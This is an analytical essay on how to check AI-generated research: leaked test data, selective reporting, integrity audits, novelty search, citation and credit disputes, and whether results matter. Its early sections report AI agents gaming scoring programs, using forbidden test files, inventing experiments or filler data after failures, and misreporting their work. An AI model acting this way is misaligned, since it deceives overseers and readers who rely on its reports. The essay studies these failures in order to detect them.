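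The next experiment checked whether test data had leaked to the model. Machine learning researchers normally train a model on some of their data and keep the rest, the test set, hidden until the end. A model that has seen the test answers can repeat them, so its score is a poor measure of how it would do on new cases. Luo and colleagues randomly gave 20 or 30 per cent of the test items the wrong label. Even a perfect model should then score only about 80 or 70 per cent, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen those labels.

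In four of 20 runs, AI Scientist v2 reported scores of at least 97 per cent after making up its own dataset or using only part of the one supplied. It hadn't looked at the test answers, but its scores came from a different test than the one it was given. The finished papers sometimes didn't mention the change of data.

Agents cheated more when cheating was easier. Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, left test files where agents could open them but told the agents not to use them to develop their methods. On tasks from MLE-Bench, a collection of machine learning competitions, agents exploited the test cases or gamed the scoring program in 88 per cent of runs. An agent that doesn't cheat in one setting may therefore still cheat in another.

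Luo and colleagues also measured how well an AI auditor could detect these problems in a set of projects, half of which had the fault it was looking for. With only the paper, it was right 51 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74 per cent of the time, though it also flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects. A newer model would probably make better use of the logs, but no auditor can detect information the author omitted by reading the paper alone.

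### Twenty analyses of pure noise

An agent that analyses the same data in enough ways will eventually find an apparent effect, even if no real one exists. A result's p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as striking. Researchers often call a result significant at the 5 per cent level if its p-value is no more than 5 per cent.

Suppose an agent runs 20 independent analyses of pure noise, each with a 95 per cent chance of finding no effect. The chance that all 20 find no effect is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the agent has about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one false positive.

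If an agent runs 20 independent analyses of noise and the paper reports only the one with the smallest p-value, readers will think chance would produce such a result only 5 per cent of the time. They can't tell from the p-value that it was selected. A p-value of 0.03 is fairly unusual for a single analysis of noise but ordinary for the smallest of 20, which is below 0.034 half the time. A paper that reports one analysis therefore has to state how many the agent ran, including those it dropped.

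Once readers know how many analyses the agent ran, they can set a stricter standard. For 20 analyses, requiring a p-value below 0.25 per cent (5 per cent divided by 20) keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5 per cent. Real analyses of one dataset usually overlap, so the risk without the correction is often lower than 64 per cent, and the correction may be too strict. The agent can avoid the problem by committing to one analysis before it sees the data. It can also repeat the significant analysis on fresh data, where a result due to noise has only a 5 per cent chance of being significant again.

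Automated systems can select results by test score, which is much like publishing the best of 20 analyses. Luo and colleagues showed each system's selection step five finished experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it 49 per cent of the time afterwards.

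Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study called InnovationEval, in which agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents' transcripts show that they knew they were doing this, but their papers mentioned it only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the investigator removed the selection that the task didn't allow. Every number came from a real run, so a search for invented data would have found nothing wrong.

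### Invented experiments and misplaced numbers

Agents also report experiments that never took place. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports that when an AI reviewer criticised a draft for having too few ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters), the writing agent often invented some, and the draft's review score went up. Telling the agent not to invent data didn't reliably stop it, but giving it enough real results to write about helped more.

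*PRBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce published physics papers, found a similar response to failed code. After an error, some agents filled the output files with fixed values or hand-fitted curves instead of fixing the program. The files had the right format, but in one condensed-matter task several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. These errors were apparent because the correct results were already known, which would not be the case for an open problem.

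*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test of AI agents on open problems. Ten scientists with links to US national laboratories proposed 15 follow-up studies to existing papers and set conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents attempted each study, producing 135 papers. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, compared the papers with the code and logs. It failed 114 of them on integrity, most often because they reported work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted the records. No paper met all the scientists' conditions.

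A paper failed if it missed a single integrity check, so the 114 failures range from serious to fairly minor. Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 90 per cent of its checks, but only four of its 15 papers passed them all. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of 15, although it was also the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude passed 12 and GPT-6 Astra had passed six, but both ranked OpenAI's agents highest. The ranking is therefore more believable than the exact number of failures.

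Alfaqeeh and colleagues then asked whether "fabrication" was the right word for these failures. Checks that compared the paper with the code failed 52 per cent of the time, while checks for results typed directly into the code failed only 1 per cent. In one typical fault, a paper claimed ten repeat runs when the agent had done nine.

They also traced individual numbers by hand. Of 211 reported results, 158 had a proper source in the agent's files and 53 did not. Forty-seven of those 53 appeared in the files but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or measure. For example, one paper reported that a method needed 1.57 times as many operations, but the only 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken. The other six weren't in the files, though the agent may have calculated some of them while writing and not saved the calculation.

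The sample deliberately included many numbers that software had already traced, so the one-quarter unsupported rate doesn't apply to all the numbers. Finding a number somewhere in the logs is poor evidence for it, because a simple search accepted at least 87 per cent of the unsupported numbers. A stricter program, which also compared the words around each number, was right about 78 of the 85 it certified. But most of the numbers it couldn't certify were also supported, so a failed trace is a reason to look further and not proof of an error. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) similarly counts claims that conflict with the evidence separately from claims that nobody can verify.

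A misplaced number and an invented one both leave the claim unsupported. An author can correct a misplaced number by finding the right run, but replacing an invented one requires a new experiment.

Other audits have also reported high totals. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80 per cent of the cases inspected. Siow and colleagues reported 3,964 integrity violations in 300 runs on mathematics and machine learning tasks, with at least one in 299 of them. Misreported work and inflated contributions made up 58 per cent of the violations. An AI system counted them. When the researchers compared it with human experts on 60 other runs, 87 per cent of its findings matched one of the experts', and it caught 83 per cent of what the experts had found. A run with one minor violation counts the same as a run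 with a fabricated experiment, so the figure of 299 out of 300 is little guide to how many of the conclusions were wrong.

Evaluators testing an AI auditor can also be wrong about which items are sound. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that an auditor flagged items its evaluators had prepared as fault-free, and some of them turned out to have real defects. Counting every such flag as a false alarm would have made the auditor look less accurate than it was.

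### Two rejected papers with real experiments

An AI agent can report its experiments accurately and still draw a conclusion they don't support. Kirgis and colleagues tested this with "shadow evaluations", in which they gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's answer. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

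The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One studied the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other looked for a way to tell when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing credits and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, debugged rented machines and wrote complete papers. The researchers fixed one fault in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts. Before the test, nine of 11 colleagues predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

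The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the tables paper 1 out of 6. In the personas paper, the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits it studied, and its measure was potentially circular. The agent's own AI reviewer had asked how a fixed list of words could measure verbosity rather than topic. In the tables paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers also found the papers very hard to read.

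The agents' own AI reviewer raised many of the same objections and never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Those changes can correct an overbroad conclusion, but they don't make up for badly chosen data. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused. The reviewer may not have been a good judge, though, since both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

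Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was instructed to check their work, caught every case. In Lee and colleagues' test, the same model failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers. The two findings are compatible because Lee and colleagues failed papers for any mismatch with the records, while Kirgis and colleagues looked for attempts to make a weak result look strong. The instruction to check the helpers' work may also have helped.

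Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The study had no comparison group of people working to the same six-day limit. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, which could have affected the design or interpretation. They repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same faults, although that agent did find a real dataset. The cases do show that completing the engineering is not enough, so a reader should not treat working code and hundreds of experiments as evidence that the conclusion is right.

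### What repeating the work can show

To show that a research agent works, developers usually report whether it completed the task or what score a reviewer gave it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of these systems, finds that evaluations rarely measure whether the results are reproducible. "Reproducible" can mean several things, and each kind of repetition detects different faults.

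| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each number to the logs | Numbers from the wrong run, or from no run | Logs that the agent filled in by hand |
| Run the same code on the same data | Results that the code doesn't produce | Leaked test data and chance findings |
| Repeat the study with new data | Chance findings, and many invented ones | A measure that misses the concept |
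| Test the claim with a different measure | Results that depend on one way of measuring | Differences between the sample and everyone else |

In the noise example, rerunning the same code would reproduce the false finding exactly, while new data would expose it 95 per cent of the time. A failed repeat is harder to interpret, because a small second study can easily miss a real but small effect. Disagreement between two laboratories is therefore a reason to compare their samples and methods before deciding which is wrong.

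*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot scientist from the 2000s that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them and ran those experiments with laboratory robots. King argues that science suits AI partly because nature, unlike a business rival, isn't trying to deceive anyone. This helps only if the data come from nature, and not from an agent that filled in a results file with made-up numbers after its code crashed.

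A robot can also easily repeat an experiment many times, which makes a chance result less likely. Repetition doesn't protect against a contaminated culture or a badly calibrated sensor, which can produce the same wrong answer every time. Another laboratory, with its own samples and instruments, is unlikely to have the same fault, just as two separately written proof checkers are unlikely to share a bug.

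## Whether the result is new and who deserves credit

A finding that replicates every time may still have been published decades ago. Proof checkers and replications test the result itself, so a reader has to search earlier work to learn whether it is new. If the search finds an earlier version, the next question is whether the people or systems announcing the result used it.

### Four meanings of "new"

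A *statement* is new if nobody had established it before. A *proof* is new if nobody had proved the statement that way before, even if the statement was already known. A result is *new to the model* if the model did not meet it in training or in anything it read while working. It is *new to the experts consulted* if they had not heard of it.

A result can be new in one of these ways and old in another. The theorem about n³ − n + 24,000,007 is probably a new statement with an essentially old proof. The mathematicians who set First Proof's problems already knew the statements, but the unpublished solutions were probably new to the systems tested. ProofCouncil produced a new proof of an old statement when it solved one of these problems by a different route.

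Which sense of "new" matters depends on the claim. Journal editors mainly care whether the statement or the proof is new to the literature. Anyone assessing what an AI system can work out for itself has to ask what was new to the model. If the experts had never heard of a result, that is only a hint that it may be new in one of the other senses, and in October 2025 OpenAI's staff treated that hint as stronger evidence than it was.

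### The Erdős problems that already had solutions

That month, OpenAI staff announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved several open problems posed by Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had in fact found existing papers that contained the solutions. The problems came from a website maintained by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who explained that he called a problem "open" if he did not know of a paper that solved it.

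The search itself was useful because it corrected the record and spared anyone who might have spent months on a solved problem. Old solutions can be very hard to find when they use different terms or appear only in passing. A reader can easily verify a successful search by checking whether the paper it found contains the solution. Jiang and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's later study of about 700 Erdős problems separates contributions that involve existing literature from other kinds of progress.

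### Why finding nothing proves little

A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Suppose half of the results a model proposes are already in the literature. Suppose also that the search engine's index contains 50 per cent of the earlier sources, the search returns 90 per cent of those, and the person comparing the statements recognises 90 per cent of the matches returned. The process then catches 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 40 per cent, of the known results. Even if it never mistakes a new result for a known one, a result for which it finds nothing still has a 37 per cent chance of being old.

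Perfect searching and comparison would reduce that figure only to 33 per cent, because half of the sources would still be missing. A complete index would reduce it to 16 per cent even if the search did not improve.

When a language model produces a result, the relevant sources include its training data. Mossel (2026) points out in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that the public cannot search the training data of most large models. Even if the data were searchable, a search might miss a known result whose author formulated it differently or wrote in another language.

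Mossel also describes how a failed search can turn into a claim of discovery. Models usually do not call a derivation their own discovery. When the user asks whether the result is new, the model answers that it searched and could not find it. The user then relies on this apparent check and declares the result new.

An exact search can also overstate novelty, because it counts trivial variations as new. Mossel cites a 2023 claim that Google DeepMind's system GNoME had discovered 2.2 million new crystal structures. Experts later found that a significant portion were chemically unstable or trivial variations of known compounds.

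### How a model repeats an argument without its source

Training does not leave a language model with a record of which document each idea came from, so, as Mossel explains, current models generally cannot trace a passage they have written back to the texts behind it. If a user later asks for references, the model may invent them. A system that looks up documents while it writes does better, but its citations can still fail to match the documents it used.

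Researchers have shown that models can reproduce passages of their training data word for word. Mossel expects models to reproduce ideas and proofs too, often in new wording, which is plausible but harder to demonstrate. If a model's proof resembles a paper in its training data, the model may have reproduced the paper's argument, or it may have arrived at a natural argument that others had also found. A near-duplicate in the training data is therefore not enough to distinguish plagiarism from reasoning, though Mossel treats it as enough. The distinction matters less for citation, because the earlier author had the idea first in either case. AGMAI accordingly asked labs to cite ideas that their models rediscover independently.

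### What experts find when they look for overlap

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (February 2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to check 50 AI-generated research documents for overlap with existing work. The experts judged that 12 of the documents (24 per cent) paraphrased earlier work or borrowed substantially from it.

The instruction probably had a large effect, because a referee who only asks whether a paper seems original relies on memory, while an expert told to look for a source searches for one. If ordinary referees had recognised only a third of the same 12 cases, they would have reported 8 per cent. The higher figure would then be the better estimate of how much borrowing there was.

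The instruction can also inflate the figure, because most papers share some methods with earlier ones, and a person told to find overlap may count a standard technique as borrowing. In the best comparison, experts would search equally hard for the sources of human and AI-generated papers, without knowing which were which. The 24 per cent figure also describes systems that are now nearly two years old.

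Later evidence from mathematics shows that better models can still borrow without credit. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) highlights several cases from First Proof's second batch in which a system solved a problem by translating an earlier published proof, keeping its terminology and notation line by line, without citing it. A human author who did this would face a charge of plagiarism. In the third batch, reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's solutions.

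OpenAI faced the same problem publicly in August 2026, when it announced ten results that Astra had produced before its release. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without properly citing them. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of a thousand or more dimensions. Its proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator, but OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own.

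The other result concerned groups, which are algebraic structures used to describe symmetry. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. Astra proved that at least one group is not, and the key step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary." Both of Astra's theorems were new, but important parts of their proofs came from earlier work.

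OpenAI first said in its press release that there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade, and later changed the wording. Miller called the omissions deliberate and systematic, and said they pointed to research misconduct. OpenAI answered that it met the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. The missing citations are a serious fault, but they don't show that anybody left them out on purpose. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge, who also criticised the release, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the group theory ideas in the paper itself, and blamed the company's publicity for ignoring them.

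Citation may be improving. Infobae reports that Hector Pasten, a mathematician at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, found better citation of other authors in the papers he looked at from OpenAI's October release, though he had read only some of the 722.

### How AViD Journal decides whether a theorem is new

When hundreds of manuscripts arrive at once, experts cannot search the literature for every theorem. Porto's paper describes AViD Journal, a program that tries to do this automatically. It extracts the theorems and lemmas from a paper's source file and has a language model write each one in Lean. Each formal statement then goes through a series of tests, starting with those that need the least computation.

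1. The program tries six of Lean's automatic tactics on the statement, giving most of them ten seconds. If one of them proves it, the verdict is that the theorem is trivial.
2. Otherwise, the program searches Mathlib. If it finds the theorem there, it compares the two proofs where it can, to see whether the new paper at least offers a new proof.
3. If the Mathlib search finds nothing, the program spends up to 15 seconds on a tactic that looks for an existing theorem that settles the statement. A success counts as a match in Mathlib.
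4. If that fails too, it searches two indexes of ordinary mathematical writing. TheoremSearch has 9.2 million statements, mostly from arXiv. Matlas has about 8 million from journals going back to 1826 and from textbooks.
5. A language model compares the candidates with the original statement. An equivalent one means that the theorem is known, and a more general or more special one goes to a person. If only different statements turn up, or none at all, the verdict is that the statement is new.

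To compare two proofs, AViD lists the definitions and earlier theorems that each one uses, after removing basic machinery that nearly every Lean proof needs. If the lists are A and B, the distance between the proofs is

1 − (number of items in both A and B) / (number of items in A or B).

The distance ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. AViD counts two proofs as different if the distance is above 0.5. Two proofs that √2 is irrational, one using divisibility by primes and the other counting factors of 2, shared 5 of 18 items, so their distance was 0.72.

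The measure compares what the formaliser wrote, which may differ from the original idea. Euclid and Euler gave quite different proofs that there are infinitely many primes. In Porto's test, the Lean version of each was a call to the same Mathlib theorem, and the distance between them fell to exactly 0.5. The threshold is also largely a guess, since only two of Porto's five test pairs constrain it.

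### What the automatic checks miss

Porto tested AViD on papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv because someone else had already proved the result. A good novelty checker should catch these papers. In the detailed study of ten papers, five of them withdrawn, AViD produced Lean statements for seven. Porto compared these with the originals and found that the four from withdrawn papers were faithful and the three from the other papers were not. One of those three covered only one direction of an "if and only if" theorem, so checking whether it was new would reveal little about whether the full theorem was.

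AViD detected none of the duplicates among the four faithful statements. The earlier results, by authors such as Hardy and Littlewood, predated online preprints. Porto then took 12 earlier works that authors had named when withdrawing their papers and searched for each by name in TheoremSearch and Matlas. Neither index contained any of them, so a better search or judge could not have helped. Matlas goes back to 1826 but covers only 180 selected journals. People who unknowingly reprove a theorem have often missed an old, established source, the kind these indexes cover worst.

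A search can also find the wrong paper. One of the withdrawn papers contained two results, and its author had credited the first to earlier work. AViD's search found that earlier work, but for the second result it missed the proof from about 1928 that had made the author withdraw the paper.

Two early faults in AViD would affect any similar tool. The first was that it reported a 2012 paper's result as already known because of a 2018 paper, until Porto made it discard anything published after the paper being checked. A dated corpus, such as the one used by another checker, PriorProof, makes such a filter possible. The second was that, for three of the seven papers, AViD's search of the indexes returned the paper itself, and the judge treated it as evidence that the result was not new.

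A search can also mistake a new theorem for a known one. When AViD searches Mathlib, it accepts the first proved theorem the search engine returns, however loosely related, because the engine gives no similarity scores. All 18 non-trivial test theorems produced a match. They were classics that are in Mathlib, but a theorem that isn't there could also produce a match.

A checker of this type would also have missed the fault in Astra's ball-packing result. It would have correctly reported that the statement was new, but AViD compares proofs only when it finds the same theorem in Mathlib, so it would not have searched for the argument from Miller's paper.

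Porto thinks automatic checks may be more useful for recent work, which is already online. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that he had found, with the help of a language model, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been an open problem since 1939. Within days, other counterexamples in higher dimensions were circulating. An index could contain all of these. But AViD dates a preprint by its arXiv number, which gives only the month, so it could not establish which of two papers from the same week came first.

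### Anthropic's enzyme announcement

People can dispute credit even when they agree on the date of publication. Anthropic said on 23 September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* in The New York Times.

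The two accounts don't contradict each other outright. "Helped discover" allows for other contributors, and a system that a laboratory has studied privately for years can still be new to the literature. But if Claude received the group's findings before it reached its conclusion, the result was not fully new to the model, and an account that leaves the group out gives Claude too much credit. How much credit Claude deserves depends on which parts of the conclusion were already in the material the group shared. Comparing a dated transcript of what the group told Claude with the group's laboratory notebooks and Claude's later analysis would do much to establish this.

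### Two accounts of the Navier–Stokes proof

Earlier that month, a dispute arose over work that its authors had not meant to share with a competitor. On 7 September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced that a fluid without viscosity, which obeys the Euler equations, can reach unlimited speed under a smooth outside force. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine. The pair had been using AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex, and Buckmaster says they had put all their drafts into Codex.

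Press reports have often made the accusation stronger than Buckmaster did. Information Age wrote that the two mathematicians alleged OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. In the statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, Buckmaster wrote, "I do not know whether our data was used," and said he was not accusing anyone of anything. He had asked OpenAI whether its model had access to the two mathematicians' Codex sessions or had trained on them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training.

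Buckmaster had other reasons for suspicion. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that OpenAI used the same broad approach as the pair, which Buckmaster said "almost nobody" else was working on. OpenAI also began its effort after hearing rumours about the pair's work.

OpenAI confirms that it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It says this news and a jump in its new model's performance led it to try the model on all the open problems. By its account, it assigned separate groups of agents to the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem with and without an outside force. Other agents first settled the Euler question without a force, which is a different result from the pair's. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It says that neither its researchers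 nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force.

OpenAI's position on whether the pair's data had helped train its models changed within days. In its announcement, OpenAI said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. The day after, it told The New York Times, in a statement that Smithsonian Magazine quotes, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training. That period includes August, when the pair made their main progress. The statement does not mention Buckmaster's earlier prompts or any of Alpöge's.

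The similarity between OpenAI's approach and Buckmaster's is weak evidence of borrowing, because both may come from the same public work. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the forcing approach the AI used, and Buckmaster credits the same two mathematicians with the ideas behind his own work. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the approach there. Proving a different theorem doesn't show that OpenAI borrowed nothing, either. Astra's theorem about packing balls was new, but it still used Miller's argument.

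The rumour may have helped OpenAI even if no data was shared, because it suggested that a famous problem was within reach and worth spending a great deal on computing to solve. Understanding AI explains that mathematicians consider it bad form to learn of a colleague's promising early results and then rush to finish first, since everyone would otherwise have to work in secret. OpenAI responds that it believed the pair already had a full Navier–Stokes solution, and that it contacted them after finishing to offer a simultaneous release.

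The two sides also describe that offer differently. OpenAI says it proposed to recognise the pair's priority in a joint announcement. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's effort, suggested that Buckmaster write the paper on the full result, credit OpenAI's model, and leave out Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. If that is accurate, the proposal would have based Alpöge's authorship on his employer rather than his contribution.

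### Records that could settle a dispute over credit

A court might not be able to settle a dispute over credit. *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* (Im, 2026) explains why under American law. Copyright protects the wording of a draft but not the ideas in it. Trade secret law requires secrecy, and a judge might find that a researcher gave this up by typing the work into a company's product. The product's terms of service may allow the company to keep and use what people enter. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection regulator, could still step in if the company made a misleading promise about privacy.

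If both sides kept the right records and made them available, the facts would be easier to establish than the law. Answering every question about the Navier–Stokes proof requires more than one record.

| Disputed point | Useful records | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| When the pair had their results | Dated drafts and Lean files | Whether anyone else saw them |
| What OpenAI told its agents | Every prompt, with its date and author | What the model had learned in training |
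| What the agents read | Logs of messages and of pages opened | The same |
| Whether the drafts entered training | Account settings and a searchable copy of the training data | Whether the drafts made any difference |

OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, which would help with the second point but not the last. Account settings also matter. Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* reports, citing OpenAI's help pages, that the company trains on individual users' content unless they opt out, but does not train on business accounts' content by default. An auditor would have to search the training data for the draft's distinctive equations and arguments, because these would remain even if names had been removed. An independent auditor could do this without making other users' data public.

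Mossel would go further and require four things for any discovery attributed to an AI system: the training code, the training data in searchable form, the model itself, and the full transcript of the work. He considers the data the most important and notes that no major commercial model comes with its training data, though IBM has released the data for its Granite models. Labs are unlikely to meet this standard soon. It would be excessive for checking only whether a theorem is true, but it is more reasonable for evaluating a claim that a model reached an idea unaided.

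OpenAI could also gather evidence by giving the same prompts and tools to a version of its model from before the pair's drafts existed, with the pair's published papers removed from the stored copy of the internet. If that version found essentially the same proof, the drafts were not necessary. A failure would be harder to interpret, since an older model may be less capable.

Mondaq's *AI, Attribution And A Race To Solve Decades Long Maths Problems* advises researchers to document from the first day who defined the problem, who made the key decisions and who checked the AI system's output. Researchers can also establish the date of a proof without revealing it by publishing it in encrypted form, as First Proof's organisers did.

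## Whether the result matters and can be understood

A dated record can show who proved a theorem first, but not whether anybody needed it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* gives a deliberately silly example of how easily true statements multiply. Joining every pair of true statements with "and" produces more true statements, which can be joined in the same way. Ten statements become about 100, then 10,000, and after four rounds about 10¹⁶. A proof checker's kernel would accept them all. Somebody has to choose which true statements deserve attention, and the usual criteria often conflict.

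### How long a problem stood and who tried it

Announcements of AI results usually emphasise how many years a problem was open. Age is good evidence of difficulty if many capable people spent those years trying to solve the problem. Many of the Erdős problems didn't get that much attention. Erdős scattered them across more than 1,000 papers, and nobody had gathered them in one place until Thomas Bloom started his website in 2023. Scientific American reports that Google's Gemini found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that solved problem 1089 without its author realising, which suggests that the problem probably wasn't very hard.

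Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes another problem whose age was misleading. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used a language model to solve problem 333. The problem was not particularly important, and a few hours later someone pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in 1977. Price's later solution to problem 1196 was a greater achievement. According to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years without success.

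It also matters how close people already were to the result. Astra's result on sofic groups built on papers from 2016 and 2019, and Francesco Fournier-Facio argues in Scientific American that these papers show mathematicians had not reached a stalemate. Astra still found the proof first, but people might not have needed much longer to find it.

Infobae reports that some of the questions in OpenAI's October release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspect the model generated them itself. OpenAI did not respond to a question about this. A question that nobody had asked before can still be a good one, but there are no earlier failed attempts to show that it was hard.

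### Consequences, methods and explanations

The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, does well on most criteria. It asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Noga Alon of Princeton, quoted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, called it "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry. In a square grid with spacing 1, a point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. With spacing 1/5, it has 12, because 25 equals 3² + 4² as well as 5² + 0². Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs can't grow faster than n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, so the exponent approaches 1 as n increases. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than that.

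Mathematicians substantially improved on the model's result within weeks, but the method behind it may matter more. The proof used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Bloom and three colleagues then used related techniques to disprove, for real numbers, a version of another Erdős conjecture, which says that a set of numbers must have many different sums or many different products. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the unit distance paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

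A result can have great potential consequences but no immediate use. The school method of multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes about n³ multiplications. In its October release, OpenAI claims a method with an exponent of 2.25, so doubling n would multiply the work by about 4.8 instead of 8. Computers spend a lot of time on such multiplications, but the advantage may appear only for enormous grids, and thezvi reports that nobody has yet found a practical case where the new method is faster.

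Problem 1196 is notable mainly because its proof explains the result. The problem concerns the possible size of primitive sets, collections of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Earlier work followed Erdős in treating it as a probability problem. GPT-5.4 Pro took a different route and proved it in less than a page. Jared Lichtman of Stanford called this a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs. By contrast, the four colour theorem is far more famous but still has no proof that lets a reader see why it is true.

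### Understanding as the aim

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston argued that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only one way to do so. He used his own early career as an example. In the 1970s he rapidly proved major theorems about foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, but few outsiders could follow his papers. Other mathematicians soon left the subject, and some advised students not to enter it because Thurston was solving all its problems. He thought that plenty of good questions remained, but that he had mostly given answers to people who wanted to understand foliations.

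Terence Tao told a Stanford symposium that the right measure of understanding is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions," according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). He calls the work of reaching that point proof digestion, which includes streamlining a proof, explaining it, and connecting it with earlier literature and future directions. Taking questions is the harder part of the test, because a speaker can recite a proof from notes without knowing what happens if one of its assumptions is dropped.

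People can understand and rework AI proofs. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and is one of the most active contributors to Bloom's website, credits AI with the ideas in many of his recent papers. He tries to understand, simplify and generalise the model's output, and says his final proofs are simpler and easier to read than ChatGPT's.

### Reading OpenAI's manuscripts

OpenAI did much less to make its October manuscripts understandable. Infobae notes that the company describes them as raw research data, not polished articles. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee, whose colleague would have thrown out one of the papers, asks in Information Age who should do the work of making sense of them.

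The papers' length and poor organisation made them harder to read. Many run to more than 100 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Peter Woit complains in *Slopocalypse* that he scrolled through a long list of papers, then realised it was only a fraction of the total, and he asks why nobody had told the model to organise them. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* cites other readers who said they found explanations and formulas that made no sense. Hector Pasten's remark about citation is more favourable, and good citations help because they show a reader which known ideas to start from.

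These are early reactions from a few people who looked at different papers, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the manuscripts are unreadable. Bad writing also doesn't show that a theorem is false. The mathematical errors are a separate problem. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that they led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts and contributed to its revision of 14 others.

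Experts can make a difficult AI proof readable, but they need time. Nine leading mathematicians assessed OpenAI's unit distance proof and presented a streamlined version in a companion paper. At nine authors per paper, companion papers for all 372 groups of results in the October release would need 3,348 authors, counting each person once per paper. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on the results, but funding can't quickly increase the number of specialists.

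### What an unread proof is good for

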